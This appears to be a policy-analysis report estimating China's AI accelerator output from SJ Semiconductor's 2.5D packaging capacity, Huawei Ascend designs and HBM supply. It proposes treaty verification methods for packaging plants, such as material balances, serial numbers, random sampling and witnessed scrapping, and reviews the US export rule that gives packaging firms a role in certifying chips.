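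The estimates for SJ Semiconductor, the best-documented 2.5D producer in China, run from 5,000 to 23,000 wafers a month. Part of the gap is a real difference between capacity, which the first method approximates, and throughput, which the second approximates. SJ Semiconductor reports that key materials are scarce, which could keep throughput below capacity. The rest of the gap comes from not knowing the price or how the spending was divided. The company could remove most of the uncertainty by disclosing its installed multi-die capacity and the share of it set up for 2.5D packages. It should have both figures, because it manages each process through a separate technology department.

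### The best public source for each field of a declaration

The table below lists sources an outsider could use to check each field of a declaration. The middle column is for a listed packaging firm like SJ Semiconductor, and the last column is for a line that belongs to an unlisted chip designer or sits inside a foundry's fab.

| Field | Listed packaging firm | In-house line |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Filings and groundbreaking announcements, which satellite images can confirm | Satellite images and press reports; a packaging hall inside a fab may leave no visible sign |
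| Owner | Periodic reports, which list major shareholders and subsidiaries | Company registry and press reports; the operator may remain in dispute, as at Guanlan |
| Process | Half-year and annual reports, which may describe each technology and its stage; teardowns | Teardowns, once a chip is available |
| Capacity | Prospectus targets for new lines; only rough estimates of what already exists | Design output in an environmental assessment, if the line has one and the figure is public |
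| Throughput | Revenue by business, a few months late and of little use without a price | Serial numbers at best |
| Customer | Shares of sales, often without names; press reports | Usually the owner, though affiliates may also use the line |
| Product | Teardowns and press reports; filings give broad categories | Teardowns and the designer's product announcements |

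## Converting packaging capacity into a number of accelerators

SJ Semiconductor's planned addition of 16,000 wafers a month could produce anywhere from about 340,000 to 3.7 million accelerators a year, depending on what the line packages and how well it runs. The best available estimate is that Huawei, China's largest accelerator designer, will make about 1.5 million in 2026. That falls within the range, but so would half or twice as many. Capacity would be a better guide to output if packaging limited production, but in 2026 the limit seems to be memory.

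### The formula

The conversion multiplies five terms:

accelerators = wafers × interposers per wafer × utilisation × yield × share of work that is accelerators

The first term is the line's capacity over the period, and utilisation is the share of that capacity the line actually used.

The last term in the formula has to be a share of wafers, not of finished units. Suppose a line uses half its wafers for accelerators on large interposers, which fit 25 to a wafer, and half for 150 mm² phone packages, which fit about 417 to a wafer. Accelerators then make up only 6% of the units, and using 6% in the formula instead of 50% would give about an eighth of the true number of accelerators.

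The formula also assumes that each accelerator has one interposer. If a design uses two, the result has to be halved.

### Interposers per wafer

A standard estimate for the number of whole pieces on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one interposer. The first part divides the area of the wafer by the area of an interposer. The second part subtracts the incomplete pieces around the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square interposer.

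A full lithography field measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², slightly more than the usable field that Hu and colleagues give. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 41 two-field interposers (1,716 mm² each), but edge losses remove about 16, leaving 25. For three-field interposers (2,574 mm² each), the same calculation gives 27 − 13 = 14. Interposer size alone therefore changes the number per wafer by a factor of about 1.8.

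The estimate is rough for pieces this large. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts and found that their accuracy depends on the area and proportions of the piece. For a three-field interposer, the edge correction removes almost half of the first term, so a small error in the correction has a large effect on the estimate.

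Drawing the layout gives a more reliable count than the formula. A five-by-five grid of 50 mm squares fits on a 300 mm wafer if the four corner squares are left out, so the wafer holds 21 interposers of 2,500 mm², where the formula gives 15. For square interposers of two fields, a similar layout holds 29, where the formula gives 25. By these counts, a wafer holds about 1.4 times as many of the smaller interposers as of the larger ones, a smaller difference than the formula gives. A plant's operator knows exactly how many interposers its layout puts on a wafer, so a declaration should state that number instead of relying on the formula.

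It isn't clear which size is more typical of current Chinese production. SJ Semiconductor can make three-field silicon interposers, but it also lists a research project to refine its process for interposers of up to two fields until it is mature enough for volume production. This suggests the company expects much of its volume at that smaller size.

### A worked example

At full use, 16,000 wafers a month is 192,000 a year, enough for 4.8 million two-field interposers or 2.7 million three-field ones. The table applies three sets of assumptions to each total. The middle yield of 80% is the packaging yield Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's accelerators. The other percentages are illustrative.

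| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of wafers used for accelerators | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Accelerators a year, three-field interposers | 340,000 | 1.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Accelerators a year, two-field interposers | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |

The highest result is about eleven times the lowest. The share of wafers used for accelerators contributes most to that spread and is also the term outsiders know least about. The 16,000 wafers include packages for phones and watches, but the prospectus figures that 陈 and 李 report don't include the share used for those packages.

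If the plant declared that 60% of its wafers were for accelerators, and inspectors could confirm it, the highest result would be less than four times the lowest. If it also declared the number of interposers per wafer, the ratio would fall to about two. Declaring either figure would reveal little about the plant's process, though competitors could learn something about its customers from the first.

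### What the accelerators contain

The number of dies and memory stacks in each accelerator determines the size of the interposer and how many accelerators a given supply of components can make. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best documented.

| Accelerator | Processor dies | Memory | Interposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Two of about 665 mm² | 128 GB, in eight HBM stacks of 16 GB | Two, both silicon |
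| Ascend 950PR | Two of about 400 mm² | 128 GB, probably not HBM | Not established |
| Ascend 950DT | The same two as the 950PR | 144 GB, or 96 GB in four HBM stacks | Not established |
| Current Cambricon accelerators | Not established | HBM, number of stacks not established | Not established |
| Current Hygon accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The figures for die size and memory come from Epoch AI. TrendForce reports that the 910C has two silicon interposers joined by an organic substrate, but it took this claim from the website Wccftech, which was citing an analyst's social media post. If the claim is right, each interposer carries one processor die and four memory stacks. With about 110 mm² for each stack and some space between the parts, an interposer would measure roughly 1,300 mm². The formula then gives 36 interposers per wafer, enough for 18 accelerators.

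Epoch AI infers that the 950PR, unlike the other accelerators, uses memory closer to LPDDR, the cheaper type found in phones and laptops, than to HBM. It bases this on the chip's low memory bandwidth and on a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processors to be HBM. Huawei may still need an interposer or bridges to connect the two processor dies to each other and to the smaller dies beside them, but no published evidence shows whether it does.

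A package can include blank pieces of silicon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the original Ascend 910 had one processor die, one input/output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies that only evened out the package. An inspector who counted eight pieces would have to know that two were blanks.

About Cambricon, Epoch AI says only that the company competes with Huawei for Chinese-made HBM. SJ Semiconductor reportedly packages chips for both Cambricon and Hygon, but an analyst can't convert wafers into a number of accelerators for either company without knowing what its packages contain.

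### Published estimates of Chinese output

Most published estimates cover Huawei alone.

| Source | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 Ascend units, mostly the 910B |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 units, of which 653,000 are the 910C |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 units |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million units |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | 2026 | About 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend products |

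The two estimates for 2025 agree closely, but they aren't independent, because both use the same count of about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues published one of the estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), where they dismissed a widely reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

*Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, relays a statement by Bloomberg's sources that 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would be roughly twice the 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimate. The figure of 1.6 million refers to dies, not accelerators. At two dies each, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies and leave 400,000 for everything else.

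Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is the most detailed, at 1.5 million Huawei accelerators: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. If Huawei also made 80% of the units, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.9 million accelerators in 2026. That is a guess, since other companies' chips may be weaker or stronger than Huawei's.

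All the estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall inside the range in the worked example, except the 300,000 implied by Bloomberg's sources, which is just below it. This match doesn't support the method, because a range that wide would probably include them anyway. The range also covers only one planned project, while the estimates cover Huawei's total production across all plants.

A treaty limit would probably be set in H100-equivalents, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the number of accelerators would also have to be converted into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million units of 2026 equal 880,000. Its method gives about 0.5 H100-equivalents for each Ascend 950 and implies about 0.8 for the older 910C. If Huawei switched packaging from the 910C to the 950, its unit count could therefore rise while its total compute stayed the same.

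### How many wafers that output would need

Running the formula backwards gives a better test than the range does. With a yield of 80%, the 910C at 18 per wafer and both versions of the 950 at 25 per wafer, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need the following capacity:

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 2,500 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 1,300 |
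| Ascend 950PR, if it uses an interposer | 750,000 | 3,100 |
| Total | 1.5 million | about 7,000 |

The figure of 25 per wafer for the 950 is an assumption. Two 400 mm² dies and four HBM stacks take up about 1,240 mm², so they would fit on a two-field interposer with room for the input and output dies.

All of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would need less than half of the planned 16,000 wafers a month. Excluding the 950PR, it would need about a quarter. SJ Semiconductor's revenue suggests very roughly that the company processed between 5,000 and 10,000 wafers a month in early 2026, including wafers for phone packages. Huawei's needs are therefore about equal to its reported supplier's throughput. DIGITIMES also lists Huawei as a source of SJ Semiconductor's orders.

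Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-die packaging, which grew by only 2.6% in the first half of the year. The growth may come later, since Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The 950PR may not use this type of packaging, or another plant may package it. Prices may also have fallen, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. SJ Semiconductor's second-half results should help to distinguish between these explanations, because a large rise in 950DT production there would show clearly in its accounts.

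### Which input limits output

Making an accelerator requires processor dies, memory and packaging capacity. The scarcest of the three limits output. The table gives an estimate for each in 2026.

| Input | Supply assumed | Accelerators it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, Chinese-made | Output of CXMT and XMC, a smaller memory maker | 240,000 of the 950DT |
| HBM, all sources | The same, plus old stocks and smuggled HBM | 750,000 of the 910C and 950DT |
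| Processor dies | All of China's leading-edge capacity | Over 5 million of the 910C |
| Packaging | 16,000 wafers a month, all for accelerators, 80% yield | 2.2 million to 3.8 million |

The HBM figures are Epoch AI's, and the figure for dies is from Patel and colleagues.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei had left from its old stocks. It starts with 13 million stacks of 16 GB and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which is 166 million GB. It then subtracts the memory used to make about 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C. One package in five fails and its memory is lost, so each good 910B uses up 80 GB instead of 64, and each good 910C uses up 160 GB instead of 128. That leaves 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

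The result is very sensitive to yield. If the yield were 90% instead of 80%, Huawei would have used less memory in the past and would need less for each new unit, so the same stock would be enough for about 410,000 new units. Patel and colleagues estimate that the whole purchase of 13 million stacks is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is right only if no package fails. At an 80% yield, it would be enough for 1.3 million.

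Patel and colleagues also estimated that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. This range is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators, but partly by coincidence. The 910C takes eight stacks and the accelerator in Epoch AI's estimate takes four, so the two estimates are based on quite different amounts of memory.

The same authors predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei used slower memory for half of its output anyway and assigned those chips to the work that depends least on memory bandwidth. A shortage of HBM limits how many HBM accelerators a country can make, but designers can still make accelerators that use other memory.

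Processor dies were scarce until recently. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM.

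Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity of its own by late 2025. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of Ascend dies per month. That can't be right, though millions per year is plausible. The formula for dies per wafer gives 80 dies of 665 mm², so 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, before defects.

Their conclusion still holds after the correction, mainly because Huawei made its dies smaller. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. A wafer would then hold about 14 good dies for the 910C, enough for seven accelerators, or about 50 for the 950, enough for 25. Making the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI estimates would take about 3,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity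 in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for those wafers, but Huawei needs only about 6% of that capacity for the 950.

The evidence on packaging is weaker because SJ Semiconductor's 16,000 wafers a month is a planned figure, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that capacity was running in 2026. If it could process only 5,000 wafers a month, packaging would limit Huawei's output almost as tightly as memory does.

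SJ Semiconductor's half-year report suggests the opposite, because the company was short of core materials rather than machines, and new equipment was going into use at the time. The report doesn't name the materials. If they included HBM, this directly supports the other evidence. If they were substrates or resins, they are a fourth scarce input.

Memory and packaging also overlap more than the table shows. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM for CXMT, so a shortage of HBM could partly be a shortage of stacking lines.

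### Why spare capacity weakens the check

Suppose a state's plants can package 3 million accelerators a year, but it has enough HBM for only 750,000. It declares its packaging capacity accurately, makes 750,000 accelerators and declares 500,000. Comparing declared output with declared capacity would not reveal to other governments that a third of the accelerators are missing, because the true output is also far below capacity.

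Now suppose the same state has plenty of HBM but its plants can package only 750,000 accelerators. It would want to run them at full capacity. If it declared 500,000, it would have to explain why a third of its packaging lines stood idle while its companies were short of accelerators. To hide the other 250,000 convincingly, it would need to hide a packaging line as well.

Packaging capacity is a close upper limit on accelerator output only when packaging is the bottleneck. For 2026, the bottleneck appears to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The planned 16,000 wafers a month could package three to five times as many accelerators as Huawei had HBM for, so a verifier would get a tighter limit by counting memory stacks. Packaging capacity still matters because a state with idle lines that obtained a large shipment of HBM could turn it into accelerators within months, without any new construction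 visible to satellites.

### When packaging could become the limit

Packaging capacity and HBM supply are both changing. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 in 2026, so memory should become less scarce.

Each accelerator will probably need more packaging in future. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve too little to provide this, because transistor density will rise by only about 20%. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both require a larger interposer.

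Larger interposers use up capacity quickly. At six fields, the size SJ Semiconductor is developing with silicon bridges, the formula gives only 4 per wafer, but a careful layout fits 8. Even at 8 per wafer and a yield of 80%, making 1.5 million such accelerators a year would take about 19,500 wafers a month, compared with 7,000 for Huawei's estimated output in 2026. The yield could well be lower for packages with so many parts.

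The planned 16,000 wafers a month would then be too few, and output would be close to the maximum that declared capacity allows. The duration of the shortage would depend on the plants SJ Semiconductor and JCET are now building, which could create a surplus again from about 2028.

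## How a packaging plant's declaration could be checked

A plant's capacity gives at best an upper limit on its output. To check the number of accelerators a plant declares, inspectors would compare it with the components that went in, the stock that remains and the units the plant scrapped. Inspectors can count the components exactly, but it is harder to establish that the scrap is real and the delivery records are complete.

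### The material balance

For each component, the number that ended up in working accelerators is

opening stock + receipts − scrap − closing stock

Scrap has to include components lost in failed packages, and closing stock has to include components in half-assembled packages. Otherwise an operator could pass off diverted units as work in progress.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 10,000 good processor dies, receives 100,000 more, scraps 8,000 and has 12,000 left at the end. It must have put the other 90,000 into working accelerators, which makes 45,000 accelerators at two dies each. If the plant declares only 42,000 accelerators, that accounts for 84,000 dies. The remaining 6,000 are missing, enough for 3,000 more accelerators.

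Inspectors can draw up the same balance for the other main components. Suppose each accelerator also takes four HBM stacks, one interposer and one substrate (all figures invented):

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Interposers | Substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Received or made | 100,000 | 200,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 |
| Scrapped | 8,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
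| Closing stock | 12,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Used in working accelerators | 90,000 | 180,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Needed for each accelerator | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerators implied | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

The design fixes the proportions, so all four columns should imply the same number of accelerators, and the ratio test checks whether they do. If the operator hid the 3,000 accelerators by overstating only its scrapped dies, the other three columns would still imply 45,000. To make all four columns fit a declaration of 42,000, the operator would have to account for 6,000 dies, 12,000 HBM stacks, 3,000 interposers and 3,000 substrates. The simplest way would be to claim that another 3,000 complete packages failed their final test, but inspectors could then ask to see those packages.

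The ratio test also works for a plant that makes two models, as long as they use dies and stacks in different proportions. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, while one version of the 950DT uses two dies and four stacks. If a plant used 90,000 dies and 240,000 stacks on these two models, it must have made 15,000 of the 910C and 30,000 of the 950DT. Telling apart two models with the same proportions would require other records, such as records of the different substrates they use.

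A balance at one plant can't detect deliveries that never entered its books. If the foundry, the memory maker and the substrate supplier all left out matching quantities, the four columns would still agree. Inspectors would need to compare the plant's receipts with its suppliers' shipments. This would make fraud harder because several companies would have to keep consistent false records, but a government that controlled or could pressure all of them might still manage it.

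### Countable items and claimed scrap

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with both countable items and material they can only measure. They can count fuel assemblies at a power reactor, but at a plant that handles uranium gas or dissolved plutonium they have to weigh and sample the material, and some difference between the books and the measurements is normal. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can reach 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses as the rough amount needed for one bomb.

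A packaging plant is much more like the reactor, because dies, stacks and substrates are separate objects. A gap of 6,000 dies can't be measurement error, so either someone made a mistake in the records or the dies went somewhere else.

The uncertainty comes from scrap, and probing produces a lot of it. At the 18% yield that Epoch AI's figures imply for the Ascend 910C's dies, the plant would keep 14 dies from each wafer and reject about 66. If the true yield were 20%, each wafer would hold 16 good dies, and an operator who reported 18% could conceal about a tenth of them. An inspector who started the balance with good dies, as in the example above, would miss this, so the balance has to start with whole wafers and cover every die on them, including the rejects.

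*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives some reason to think this kind of accounting can work. IAEA inspectors regularly check the nuclear material that states declare, verify the layout of each facility and keep it under surveillance. The strongest version of this system has no known major failure, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because the strongest systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. The older, weaker system failed several times, mainly because it focused on declared sites and missed secret ones.

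### Records of wafers the plant doesn't own

A merchant plant's financial accounts are a poor basis for the material balance. SJ Semiconductor buys its own raw and auxiliary materials, but its customers supply the wafers. Its balance sheet probably doesn't include the customers' dies, so a thousand wafers could disappear without changing its reported assets. HBM stacks might belong to either the plant or its customers.

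Inspectors would therefore need custody records showing who handed over each batch, when, how many items it contained and where it went next. These records would also have to cover dies that leave without being packaged. SJ Semiconductor sells probing as a separate service, so a customer may send in a wafer for testing and then take it back. In the invented example, the plant could claim to have returned the 6,000 missing dies to their owner. Inspectors could verify this only if the owner could produce the dies or show which other plant received them.

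The company probably keeps much of this information already. It holds international certifications that cover quality, information security, customs and the car industry, and carmakers generally expect suppliers to trace faulty parts back to a production batch. But batch records may be too coarse for an inspector. If a batch contains 25 wafers and the plant knows only that some dies from the batch went into a certain group of packages, a few hundred dies could go missing without leaving an obvious gap in the records.

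### Serial numbers fixed at packaging

Serial numbers are more precise than batch records, provided the plant assigns one to each package when it first joins the processor and memory, and later accounts for every number. The inspectorate would issue the numbers, and inspectors could match them against the data-centre register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A number printed on the lid isn't enough, because a plant could print the same number on two lids or move a lid to another package. The inspectorate could link the number to an electronic identity stored in the processor, which a reader could check at the data centre. Scher and Thiergart discuss a more ambitious version in which each chip uses a secret key to prove its location remotely. They warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A packaging plant would be a sensible place to register such keys,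 but the material balance doesn't depend on them.

Tracing requires the dies to have identities too. A wafer number and the die's position on the wafer are enough, provided the plant records which dies went into which package. This would also prevent the operator from presenting the same reject twice, once as a probing failure and again as a die lost in assembly.

Consecutive serial numbers make gaps obvious, but they let competitors estimate output from a few purchased chips. The inspectorate could prevent this by issuing numbers in scrambled order and keeping the full list itself.

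### How many items inspectors need to check

Inspectors don't have to trace every die. If a share *f* of the items is bad and they check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance, they need to check 299 items if 1% are bad, and 59 if 5% are bad.

In the invented example, 6,000 of the 110,000 dies in stock or received during the year are missing, or about 5.5%. Suppose inspectors picked 54 dies at random from the foundry's shipment records and the opening inventory, then asked the plant to show where each one went. They would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the plant couldn't account for. They could do this in a few days.

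To find undeclared accelerators, inspectors have to start with what entered the plant, not with the list of declared units. If they tested 299 of the 42,000 declared ones, they could confirm that those units were the declared model, but they would learn nothing about the 3,000 that the plant never declared.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Inspectors choose the items at random from a complete list, and the operator can't predict which ones they will choose.
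- The operator can't swap or repair an item after they have chosen it.
- The check always recognises a bad item. If it catches only 80% of them, the sample for a 1% violation rises from 299 to 373.
- The whole group is much larger than the sample. For small groups the formula asks for more checks than necessary. In a group of 500 with five bad items, about 225 checks are enough.

Small samples also add up over time. If a plant diverted 1% of its dies every month and inspectors traced 59 each month, they would have a 45% chance of catching it in the first month and a 99.9% chance within a year. Inspectors would need larger samples if an agreement required warning within weeks, but might not if it limited annual production.

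One untraceable die doesn't prove a violation, because plants lose parts and clerks enter wrong numbers. The agreement would need to specify a follow-up, such as a larger sample or a full count, before anyone could treat the result as evidence of cheating.

### Witnessed scrapping

In the example, the operator's best cover story was that 3,000 more packages had failed. The plant really had 1,000 failures, so it would now have to present 4,000 failed packages, 3,000 of them fake. A random sample of three would have a 98% chance of including at least one fake.

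The agreement could require the plant to keep all rejects in sealed containers until inspectors arrived. The inspectors would count them, examine a sample and watch the plant crush them all. They wouldn't have to test whether a reject was faulty, because even a working accelerator can't be used once it's crushed. They would only need to confirm that the rejects contained real processor dies and memory, which they could do with X-rays and the recorded identities. This would avoid an electrical test, which would require the customer's test program and so might reveal a good deal about the chip.

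An operator could build dummy packages from dies that had failed probing, since it would have plenty of them. The dummies would also need HBM, and working stacks are the scarcest component. Failed stacks would be cheaper, so the balance would also have to cover the memory maker's rejects.

Customers would object to destroying everything at once, because engineers learn from faulty units. The plant could send a small number to the customer's laboratory under their existing serial numbers, and the customer would later return them for destruction. Storage would take little space, since 4,000 packages measuring 75 by 75 by 5 mm occupy about 110 litres without their trays.

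### Cameras and gates

The same small size makes theft easier. The 3,000 diverted accelerators in the example would fit into a few suitcases.

Arms control inspectors have monitored factory exits before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, US inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They were looking for objects several metres long. Inspectors at a packaging plant would have to check staff bags, waste, spare machine parts and large shipments of phone chips.

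It would be easier to put the boundary around the hall where the plant bonds processors to memory. That hall has fewer doors, and most of what passes through them is relevant. Inspectors could seal containers of finished accelerators and rejects as they left, and search other traffic at random. They could also count incoming components. Plants usually move wafers in closed pods of up to 25, so a camera would show the pod but not its contents. But a full-thickness 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g, so weighing the pod could show whether it held 24 or 25.

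Cameras inside the hall could cover the bonding machines, the saw that separates the modules and the scrap store. The inspectorate would need seals on the cameras and a way to detect altered footage, because the operator controls the building and its power supply. A camera failure should lead to a count of the stock, because the operator might otherwise disable the cameras to avoid being recorded.

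Employees are another source of evidence, since they may know about a second set of books that no sample would reveal. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify claims, including those about chip production. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state could stop workers from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews.

### Protecting customers' designs

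A packaging plant handles unreleased products from competing companies, so customers would want strict limits on what inspectors see. The balance requires the number of dies and memory stacks in each model, their approximate size and the plant's records of where they went, but not circuit layouts, software or prices. The plant could replace customers' names with codes, although inspectors would need to know which customer each code stood for when they compared the plant's records with that customer's.

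The assembly process helps hide chip designs from inspectors, because the plant bonds the dies face down, which covers their circuits. Before that step, the plant could cover exposed wafers or keep them in their pods. Where inspectors need an X-ray, a machine built by both sides could compare the package with an agreed template and show only whether it matched. The two governments would have to trust the machine, and agreeing on its design might take longer than agreeing on the inspections.

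Some information would still leak. Anyone who counted a plant's output would learn how well its customers were doing, and frequent visits would reveal its yields. Nuclear precedents suggest governments sometimes accept such exposure. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Those governments considered the danger serious enough to justify the exposure, but it isn't clear that the US or Chinese government sees AI chips that way.

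### What the proposals claim about feasibility and cost

Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical verification methods they survey to need years of research. They think greater physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if states let them in. Most of the methods above, such as counting, sealing and witnessing destruction, need no new technology, although nobody has published a trial of them at a packaging plant that handles accelerators.

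The existing cost estimate doesn't cover packaging plants either, only data centres that develop AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes a rough calculation that the direct burden of inspecting these data centres, counting both funding and interruptions to facilities, would be similar to or lower than what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation.

By a rough calculation, inspectors would cost little compared with a plant's income. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so three posts, at the entrance, the saw and the scrap store, would need 15. If each person cost RMB 2 million a year, including travel and support, the total would be RMB 30 million, less than half a percent of SJ Semiconductor's annual revenue at its rate in early 2026. Interruptions could cost much more. If the bonding line stopped for two days every month for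 stocktaking, it would lose about 7% of its working time, so inspectors would have to count while production continued.

States could also start with a smaller arrangement. The strongest nuclear verification systems all developed from weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. A trial at one plant in each country would show how often honest records fail to balance. Without that figure, inspectors wouldn't know whether a gap of 50 dies was suspicious.

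### The US rule that gives packaging firms a certifying role

The United States already asks some packaging firms to certify what is in a chip. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through intermediaries that lied to foundries about their designs.

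Packaging offered one way around earlier guidance, which told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order a die with just under that many transistors and have another company combine it with more silicon, so the foundry would never see the final product. The Bureau therefore wanted measures that companies could check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packaging firm knows how many dies went into the package.

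The rule starts from a presumption. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export or transfer a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, the rule treats it as a restricted data-centre chip. The January 2025 text gives three ways to overcome this:

| Who certifies | What they certify | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Computing performance is below the control limits | The designer is on an approved list or meets the criteria for "authorized" status |
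| Foundry | Transistor count is below the limit | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other listed countries |
| Packaging firm | Transistor count is below the limit | The firm is on an approved list |

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. A package without HBM can have up to 35 billion if exported in 2027, and up to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error. Another passage applies the presumption to packages "below" the limits, although the Bureau's explanation refers to packages that exceed them. A state could use mistakes like these in a treaty annex as an excuse to argue for years.

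A company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. This usually overstates the true number, so a result below the limit is safe. If the result is close to the limit, the company can use software to count the transistors in the design file. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 160 mm² die counts as 16 billion, well below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 32 billion, which is over the limit, but only a company that knows what the package contains can tell.

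The first list of approved packaging firms has 24 names, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security compiled it from public and government information. Companies that apply later must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join, which excludes JCET and Tongfu. SJ Semiconductor is registered in the Cayman Islands, but it would have little chance of approval because its offices are in Jiangyin and it is on the Entity List.

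The rule treats plants in China less consistently than companies from China. A foundry can't use its own certificate if it packages the chip in China. The route for approved packaging firms doesn't specify a location, so an approved foreign firm could apparently certify chips from a plant it owns in China. Other export restrictions might still block the transaction.

### Later changes to the rule

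The Bureau of Industry and Security has revised the arrangement several times. In February 2025, it corrected the licence requirement for the chips concerned. In April 2026, it extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from April 13 to December 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Designers who apply by then can count as authorised for another 180 days.

A larger change took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers from outside Taiwan and two groups of countries that the US favours can't become authorised, which particularly affects Israeli companies. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation from January 2025 that required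 a licence for these chips worldwide. The government hadn't enforced that regulation, so the presumption against foundries and packaging firms had less practical force in its first two years than its text suggests.

The arrangement may change again, since the Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

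### What a treaty could borrow

The part of the US rule most useful to a treaty is its way of describing a chip. Inspectors can measure a die's area, and the foundry's records show its process. The transistor count covers the whole package, so a designer can't get under the limit by splitting a processor into smaller dies. It can also cover accelerators without HBM. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the two 400 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 950PR would count as 72 billion transistors, far above even the 2029 limit.

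A transistor count alone would be too broad a definition of an AI chip. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor, has 57 billion transistors. The US rule handles this by letting approved designers certify that such a chip falls outside the controls. A treaty would need a similar exemption, and inspectors would have to check that states didn't abuse it.

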